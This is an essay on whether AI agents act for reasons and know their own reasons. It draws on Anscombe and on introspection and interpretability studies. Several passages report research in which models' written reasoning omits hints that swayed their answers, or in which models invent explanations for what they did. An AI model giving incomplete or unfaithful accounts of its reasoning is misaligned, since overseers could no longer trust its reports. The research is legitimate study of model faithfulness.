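The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought we should decide whether a system has beliefs and desires by asking how best to predict what it will do. Sometimes we can take the physical stance and use the laws of physics. We can also take the design stance and assume that the thing will work as its designers meant it to, as we do with an alarm clock. Or we can take the intentional stance, in which we work out what the system ought to believe and want, and predict that it will act rationally on that basis. To play well against a chess computer, we have to ask questions like whether it wants our bishop, because nobody can play well by thinking about its circuits. For Dennett, a system really does have beliefs and desires if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour reliably and in great detail.

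List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, uses the same method but interprets its success differently. If the best explanation of a system's behavior treats it as an agent, List regards this as evidence that it is one, just as the success of explanations that mention gravity is evidence that gravity exists. On this view, agency is a real feature of the system, and we could be wrong about whether the system has it.

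List argues that we can describe the same thing at different levels, in reply to the objection that the coding agent is only a mechanism carrying out calculations. People are made of cells, but knowing what someone wanted from an election helps us understand why she voted as she did in a way that a list of the neurons that fired doesn't. Similarly, describing the coding agent as wanting the booking test to pass lets us predict what it will probably do if the first edit fails, which we couldn't do from a list of its calculations.

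An onlooker could therefore answer "Why?" for the coding agent by pointing to the failed test, just as Anscombe's onlooker answers it for the cat by pointing to the bird. Anyone who thinks this is enough for the cat needs a reason to deny that it is enough for the agent.

List's view is less helpful about what connects the agent's aim to its action. He thinks a system controls what it does if its goals make the difference, meaning that it wouldn't have acted without the goal and would have acted the same way with the same goal in similar circumstances. The nervous thief may satisfy both conditions. He wouldn't have trembled if he hadn't meant to signal, and he might tremble whenever he meant to signal, but he wasn't trembling intentionally. So even if the wish to release the program makes the difference to the edit in List's sense, we still have to ask whether the agent edits the line for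 that reason.

### Does the agent want anything?

If Anscombe is right that only creatures with sensation can try to get things, the coding agent wants nothing unless reading an error message counts as perception. Other philosophers have reached a similar conclusion without relying on sensation.

Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, takes the intentional stance and finds that language models have a great many beliefs but only one basic desire. He asked ChatGPT where the novelist Balzac married, whether Balzac was in Rome that day, and where Sally should go to see the town where her favourite author, Balzac, was married. Its answers all fitted the belief that Balzac was married in Berdychiv, Ukraine. Frankish thinks that nobody could have predicted these answers without ascribing that belief to ChatGPT.

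When we take the intentional stance, we ascribe to a system the desires it ought to have, given its needs. We expect an animal that is short of water to want a drink, for example. A language model has no needs, so Frankish sees no reason to suppose that it wants to inform or advise anyone. He proposes that it wants only to play what he calls the chat game, in which the player has to produce replies that would be cooperative by the standards of human conversation. On this view, a model that writes "You should see a doctor" is making a move in a game, like a chess computer that takes a bishop, rather than advising anyone.

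Frankish argues that people aren't only playing the chat game, as he thinks chatbots are, because their talk is connected with everything else they do. He was writing about chatbots that only produced text for someone to read. A coding agent's words are connected with the rest of what it does, since it says that the booking test is failing and then changes the program. By Frankish's own standard, we now have some reason to ascribe to it a wish to get the program released. He could reply that this wish only serves a more basic desire to follow instructions, but a person who wanted only to follow instructions would still act for reasons.

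If we keep asking the coding agent "What for?", it will probably say that the company asked for the release, or that guests need to book their rooms. These answers have the form of a desirability characterisation, and if a receptionist gave them, we would stop asking. But we can't tell from the words whether the agent sees anything good in helping the guests, or is just producing the kind of thing people write when asked why they fixed a booking program.

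Barandiaran and Almendros think that nothing can be good or bad for a language model. They take a bacterium swimming towards sugar as a clear case of agency and find three conditions it meets. The bacterium continually makes and maintains itself, so there is a definite thing that is acting. Because it has to keep itself going, some things, such as sugar, are good for it and others, such as poisons, are bad. It also adjusts its relation to its surroundings by swimming, instead of being carried along.

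They argue that a language model fails the first two conditions and only partly meets the third. It doesn't maintain itself, since people and machines keep it running. Its standards of success come from the people who trained it, and it loses nothing if it fails. It mostly responds to what others send it, though they accept that tools, memory and planning let an agent initiate more of what happens.

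A bacterium meets all three conditions of this account of agency, even though we can't ask it for its reason for swimming. People also often act for reasons that have nothing to do with staying alive, as when a soldier throws himself on a grenade. Barandiaran and Almendros can explain this case because they think people also try to preserve their habits and their idea of who they are. The soldier may be preserving his identity as a loyal friend.

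It is harder to see why it should matter that a model's goals came from its training. People get many of their goals from parents and managers, and can still act on them. Barandiaran and Almendros have a stronger argument when they say that the model has nothing at stake. If the release fails, the company loses money and its guests are annoyed, but it is hard to say how this is bad for the coding agent. That is a good reason to doubt that the agent cares about the release, but it doesn't show that the agent isn't aiming at it.

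### Does the agent know what it is doing?

Suppose we ask the coding agent on Friday why it edited line 212 on Monday. According to Barandiaran and Almendros, a model keeps no internal trace of what it has processed, and the only record is the text, which is fed back into the model at the next step. They compare the model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and depends on notes and photographs. On Friday the agent has to find out what it did by reading the record, as the detective could find out what the shopper bought.

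While working, however, the agent may write "I'll change line 212 to accept fourteen nights" before it issues the command. This sentence is more like the shopper's list, because it comes before the edit and what the agent does next has to match it. The agent also resembles Anscombe's man who directs a building project only by giving orders, since it has no limbs to watch and changes the program only by issuing commands.

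The comparison explains how the agent's words could be practical, but not why they should count as knowledge. A printed recipe also comes before the cake and sets a standard for it, but a recipe has no knowledge. One difference is that the agent both produces the plan and uses it. There is some evidence on the separate question of whether it also has any knowledge of its own states. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, found that models can sometimes detect and name a concept that an experimenter has planted in their internal states.

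Zhang and Varshney, in *Conceptualizing Agency*, apply Anscombe to people who use AI. In their example, a man drawing a robot can say why he is moving his pencil. He then has an AI tool draw the robot's arm. If someone asks why he shaded the arm that way, he can only say this is how the AI did it. Zhang and Varshney conclude that the tool has reduced his practical knowledge of his own work.

People who work together also do things whose purpose they don't fully know. A sailor hauling on a rope in a storm may not know the captain's plan, but he can say that the captain knows it. Zhang and Varshney don't think the man with the drawing can rely on the AI tool in the same way. In their view, giving reasons requires two conscious beings who recognise each other as conscious, so an AI system's explanations can only simulate it, and even a perfect simulation would not be the real thing.

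Anscombe does not make this a condition for the question "Why?" to apply. If a programmer tells the coding agent that the hotel never takes bookings of more than thirteen nights, the agent can agree that the test is wrong and restore the old line. This looks much like arguing with the guest who hung up his hat. Zhang and Varshney would say the agent has no real understanding to contribute, but much of their argument depends on their assumption that it isn't conscious.

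Their example does raise a good question about whose action the edit is. The manager who asked for the release knows that she is getting the program released, but she has never heard of line 212. So if the agent doesn't edit the line intentionally, nobody does. A washing machine's designers intended its drum to spin at a particular speed, even if nobody using it does, but nobody at the company that built the coding agent decided on a change to line 212. Chiappetta and Mahari point out in *Intentionality is a Design Decision* (2026) that this causes a problem for the law when something goes wrong, because the harm may come from a chain of steps that no person chose or foresaw.

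### Whose mistake is it?

Suppose the coding agent writes "I'll change line 212" and then changes line 221. Like the shopper who bought margarine, it should correct the edit rather than the statement.

Barandiaran and Almendros say that models never realise they have made a mistake unless someone prompts them. That may be true of a chatbot that answers a question and stops, but not of a coding agent that runs the tests, finds that one still fails and goes back to see what it changed. They might reply that the failed test is itself a prompt, but Anscombe's shopper also notices his mistake only by seeing what is in his basket.

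We could still doubt that the mistake is the agent's own. In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) compares a person who wrongly thinks there is a dog in the yard with a thermometer that gives the wrong temperature. The thermometer is malfunctioning rather than mistaken, because its reading means something only to us. Keshet thinks language models are like the thermometer. At each step a model calculates the probability of each possible next piece of text, and the system then picks one, often with some randomness. He argues that this is not choosing, because nobody weighs the alternatives or stands by the result. A model may write that people ought to keep their promises and later justify breaking one, without treating either statement as binding.

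Keshet is right that randomness doesn't turn a calculation into a choice, but it doesn't rule out choice either. If the coding agent always picked the most probable text, it would probably still edit line 212, and we would have the same questions about why. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, dispute the thermometer comparison more directly. They survey several philosophical theories of what makes an internal state represent something, and argue that language models meet important conditions of each.

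Keshet also says that models learn only to predict the next piece of text in human writing, and that random selection plays no part in their training. This leaves out reinforcement learning, which Barandiaran and Almendros describe. In reinforcement learning, a model makes several attempts at a task and is trained to make attempts like the ones that scored well more often. Developers can train a coding agent this way by scoring its programs on whether they pass tests, so that its training depends on what works and not only on what people have written. Keshet could answer that the tests are still somebody else's standard, which the agent has never made its own.

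His strongest point is about commitment, but he makes it in an argument about moral responsibility, and acting for a reason may require less. A dog isn't responsible for ruining the door, but it may still have been trying to get the meat. The philosopher Iwan Williams thinks we may not be able to give a simple yes or no answer about whether language models have intentions. In the AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *Do Language Models Have Intentions?*, he suggests that intentions have a cluster of features, including planning, commitment and a role in directing behaviour, and that a model's states might have some of these but not others.

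Chiappetta and Mahari propose to measure something like commitment by interrupting a system and seeing whether it keeps to its plan. This is one of five features they would score from 0 to 4, though nobody has yet validated the scores. The coding agent might do well if we interrupted it for an hour. But suppose that on Monday it assures the manager that it won't change the room prices, and on Tuesday the company restarts it without Monday's record, and it changes them. A person who did this would have broken her word or forgotten it, and we could remind her of what she had said. If we show the agent the record, it may apologise and restore the prices, but it would have to trust us that the promise was its own.

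## Do language models know why they did what they did?

When the coding agent explains on Friday why it edited line 212 on Monday, its only evidence is Monday's record. A programmer who had never seen the booking program could read the same record, see that the edit followed a failed test, and give the same explanation.

Asking sooner doesn't remove the problem. Even a minute after the edit, the agent can read what it wrote, so its answer to "Why?" may be a plausible story based on that text. Such a story may match the true explanation word for word, so researchers can't tell them apart by studying the answer. Instead, they change what guides the model and check whether its answers change to match.

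Whether a language model knows why it did something depends largely on what we expect it to know. Anscombe's man at the pump knows that he is pumping, and why, but he knows nothing about the substances in his nerve fibres. Similarly, a model that can't describe its own calculations may still know what it is doing and why.

### Describing a taste nobody described

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, come closest to testing whether a model knows its reasons. They trained the openly available Qwen3 models to make choices for a hundred invented characters. One character, Gregor Samsa, chooses between washing machines that differ in five ways, such as noise and price. The researchers randomly set how much each feature mattered to him and trained the model on the choices he would make, without stating his preferences. They then asked the model how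 much weight Samsa would give each feature, in a separate conversation that included none of its choices.

The largest version learned to choose well long before it could describe how it was choosing. At an early stage of training, the weights behind its choices correlated at 0.82 with the hidden weights, but the weights it reported correlated at only 0.25 with those behind its choices. After more training on choices alone, these figures rose to 0.92 and 0.83, which made its reports about as accurate as those of people choosing homes. Smaller versions learned to choose almost as well but didn't learn to report their weights accurately.

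A report can be accurate by coincidence, so Atkinson and colleagues also looked for a shared cause of models' choices and reports by comparing the parts of the network that mattered for each. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the similarity averaged 0.34 in models that reported accurately and 0.08 in models that didn't. The accurate reports therefore seem to draw at least partly on what guided the choices.

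This is relevant to knowing one's reasons, since a buyer can count quietness in a washing machine's favour. But the model reported Samsa's general taste, and an assistant who shops for him might know that taste without being able to say why she chose a particular machine.

According to Lindsey, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models to make risky decisions, and the models then described themselves as risk-seeking when asked. This is knowledge of a disposition, like knowing that one is impatient. It would give the model's reason for taking a particular bet only if the model took the bet for the sake of the risk.

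Such self-descriptions may also be weaker evidence of self-knowledge than they seem. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found that a very small change to a model was enough to produce them. Adding a single fixed pattern to the model's internal activity had nearly the same effect as the training. Perhaps the pattern makes the model more likely both to take risky bets and to use words like "risk-seeking". The description would then be true and have the same cause as the bets, even if the model had not recognised anything about itself.

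### Hints that go unmentioned

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning can leave out something that influenced the answer. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested twelve openly available models on 498 multiple-choice questions, adding hints that pointed to one of the answers. Some hints gave the user's opinion, for example, and others put the answer in the data attached to the question. When a hint changed a model's answer, Young checked whether the written reasoning acknowledged the hint. Over 41,832 runs, the rate of acknowledgement ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models.

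Young took the six kinds of hint from a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes Claude. In that study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using a hint in only 25% of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. None of these figures is very precise, because it is often unclear whether a piece of reasoning acknowledges a hint. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

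A model that leaves out a hint when explaining its answer may be wrong about its reason or only ignorant of a cause, depending on the hint. A student who copies C from an answer key, then explains her choice by talking about enzymes, has not given her reason. But suppose a small square happened to mark the right answer in every practice question, and she came to favour the marked option without noticing. She is then ignorant of a cause, like the shoppers who didn't know they favoured the stockings on the right. The experiments include both kinds of hint, so a low score doesn't by itself show that a model doesn't know its reasons.

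*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) also defends the models, arguing that a model does many calculations at once, so any written account must leave most of them out, and one that omits the hint may be incomplete rather than false. This is a fair point about the small square. It is less convincing about the answer key, because if the key settled the answer, a page about enzymes is not merely incomplete. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found similar problems without planting any hints. Models sometimes gave the same yes-or-no answer to two opposite questions and supported it with different reasoning each time. The reasoning is unlikely to have settled the answer in both cases.

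Young also searched for keywords and found that models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of cases in their preliminary reasoning, but in only about 28.6% in their answers to the user. Young thinks the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it. If so, they are failing to be truthful about something they have already put into words, which is a different fault from not knowing it. But answers are usually much shorter than the reasoning behind them, which may explain some of the gap.

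### "Did you mean to say that?"

A model can know what it is doing only if it is doing something more than producing one word after another. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku does more than this when it writes verse, because it plans rhymes in advance. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Before it began the second line, its internal activity represented "rabbit" and "habit" as possible endings. When the researchers suppressed these representations and inserted one for "green", the likely ending changed, but only if they intervened at the end of the first line. They found planned words in about half the poems they studied, and Maar et al. have since found similar planning in other models.

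So if we asked Haiku why it wrote "starving", a true answer would be that it was leading up to "rabbit". But the experiment doesn't show that Haiku could give this answer for the right reason, because it could also work the answer out afterwards by reading the couplet, as we can.

Two further experiments test whether a model can use its earlier plan to recognise what it has done. In Lindsey's experiment, Claude was asked what word came to mind when it read a sentence. Lindsey replaced its answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that word or had said it by accident. Claude usually replied that it was an accident. Lindsey then repeated the conversation, but planted the pattern of activity for "bread" in the model while it was reading the sentence. Claude Opus 4.1 now said more often that it had meant to say "bread". Planting the pattern only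 after the answer did not have this effect. Claude therefore seems to have used its earlier internal state, and not just the text, to decide whether it had intended the word.

Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, ran a similar experiment on Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model. When they asked it to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, it had largely settled on one before writing its first word. Sometimes they began the answer for it with "Haggis is", then asked whether someone else had written the opening. The model often correctly reported that someone had. But when they replaced what it had stored while reading the question with what it stores when asked to describe haggis, it accepted the opening as its own. Across five topics, the probability that it would report an inserted opening was between 0.56 and 0.99 before the swap. Afterwards it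 was below 0.01 for four topics and 0.16 for the fifth. The opposite swap made the model deny writing answers it had produced without an inserted opening.

Asvin G. and Lindsey conclude that the model compares its stored intention with what it has written. But their swap also replaces the model's record of the question. If that record is now "Describe haggis", an answer that begins "Haggis is" will look natural whether or not the model remembers any intention. Lindsey's earlier experiment is more convincing here because it included a check that Claude could still copy the original sentence correctly.

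These results are the most relevant to practical knowledge because they concern knowing what one is doing. Claude is in some ways like the man with the shopping list, who knows without looking that he meant to buy butter but has to look in his basket to discover that he picked up margarine. When nothing goes wrong, though, the shopper knows that he is buying butter without comparing his list with his basket. Neither experiment shows that a model knows what it is writing without reading it back.

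The experiments also give us little reason to trust what the models say about their reasons. When the planted pattern led Claude to accept "bread" as intended, it made up an explanation of why bread had come to mind. People did much the same when they defended a photograph they hadn't chosen.

### Whose work is it?

The coding agent faces this problem whenever it returns to an old task, because it has to recognise Monday's edit as its own before it can explain it. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can recognise their own words. They asked about harmless preferences, such as whether the model would choose independent or blockbuster video games, and inserted text in which the model seemed to argue for the option it normally rejects. When asked whether anyone had tampered with its words, Claude Opus 4.5 detected between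 9% and 35% of these insertions, depending on their position, and never disowned text it had written. With the most helpful questions, it detected 95% of insertions into its reasoning.

With longer records, the results depended on the model and the kind of record. Claude Opus 4.5 was good at telling its own programming work from other models' but was close to chance with ordinary conversations, while GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern. Irrelevant clues also affected the models' judgments. In programming records, GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini models were more likely to claim work as their own if it had succeeded, and Claude Opus 4.6 disowned almost everything, including most of its own successful work. Claude Opus 4.5 relied partly on hidden formatting marks that the testing software had left in some messages, and its answers changed substantially when the researchers removed them.

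A detective would decide who wrote something in the same way. If the coding agent says on Friday, "I edited line 212 to make the test pass", even the word "I" may rest on evidence of this kind. A person who finds a note in her own handwriting from ten years ago may also have to work out from evidence what she was trying to do when she wrote it. But we assume that she knew at the time, so the more important question about the agent is what it knew on Monday, when it made the edit.

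### Knowing one's own machinery

Much research on introspection in models tests whether they can detect states that researchers have planted in them. The most recent results are discouraging. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), researchers planted a state that represents pain. The state changed how models behaved, and the researchers could train a model to name it without error. But without such training, only one of the researchers' ways of asking led models to report the state more often than in comparison trials, and the difference was 2.2 percentage points.

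Lindsey had found more positive evidence in Claude Opus 4.1, after telling the model that someone might plant thoughts in it and asking whether it detected any. When a concept was planted, the model detected and correctly named it about 20% of the time. It raised no false alarms in a hundred trials with nothing planted. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) object that a model might detect only that something is unusual. They gave four other models unusual prompts that pushed them towards a concept without directly altering their internal states, and the models often reported that someone had tampered with them. Training can greatly improve detection, however, and *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that one group trained models to detect up to 95.5% of planted patterns.

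In Anscombe's account, a planted thought is closest to a mental cause, such as the bark that made a man jump. It is neither something the model is doing nor a reason for doing anything. If a pain state changes what a model does and the model can't report that state, it can't report the mental cause of its behaviour, though people couldn't report the words that brought "Tide" to mind either.

Other experiments concern only the mechanism. Some models send each word to a few of their many small networks, called "experts". Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, trained models to report which expert had ranked highest for a given word, in one case from among 256 experts. Geiping compares this ability to proprioception, the sense of where one's limbs are, which is also Anscombe's standard example of knowledge without observation. But a model doesn't choose an expert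 in order to do anything, the way a man moves his arm in order to pump. The experts are more like the pumper's nerve fibres than his arm, and knowing every substance those fibres were producing wouldn't help him tell us why he was pumping.

When Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added two numbers, they found that its account of its method didn't match what it had done. A student who says she carried the one when she really counted on her fingers is wrong about something she did. But Haiku's process was more like recognising a face, which most people do without being able to say how, than like a series of steps taken for a purpose. Its mistake does show that it will supply an explanation when it doesn't have one, which is a good reason to be cautious about its other answers.

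### Is this practical knowledge?

Asvin G. and Lindsey make the best case that models are beginning to know what they are doing. A model trained only to predict other people's text can't affect what it will read next. Once developers train it to produce its own answers, its words become part of what it reads, and it can benefit from recognising them as its own. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that models are much less uncertain about the next word when continuing their own text than when continuing someone else's. If a model's intention to write about haggis both guides what it writes and lets it recognise the result as its own, it partly resembles practical knowledge, which Anscombe described as the cause of what it understands, and differs from the detective's list, which had no influence on what the shopper bought.

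These results are also early, and newer models may not have the same limits. Llama-3.1-70B was already well behind the best models when it was tested, and the most capable models in Lindsey's experiments, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, generally did best.

But most research on introspection concerns a different kind of knowledge. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence as mixed on whether models have better access to their own states than an outside observer has. In one experiment, a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour did. In another, models' judgments about grammar matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

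Even clear success on such tests would not amount to practical knowledge. Geiping requires that the state a model reports exist independently of the report, and Singh and colleagues want evidence that a model represents its own representations. These are reasonable requirements for knowledge of one's own internal states, but such knowledge is speculative, like the detective's. A patient watching a perfect scan of her own brain would have a great deal of speculative knowledge, but she would not need the scan to know that she was making breakfast.

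It would therefore be more useful to see what a model does when its words don't match what it set out to do. Claude Opus 4.5 went back to its usual preference without reporting the tampering in about a quarter of the trials in which Wang and colleagues had altered its reasoning or an earlier answer. It wrote that it would choose the independent games after all, much as the shopper puts back the margarine and picks up the butter.

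But Lindsey, discussing the "bread" experiment, distinguishes two ways this could happen. The model might be returning to an intention it had already formed, or it might be rereading the question and working out afresh what it would say. In the second case, it would be like a woman who finds a half-finished letter on her desk that someone else began. She can cross out a sentence that doesn't sound like her and continue in her own style, even with no memory of writing it.
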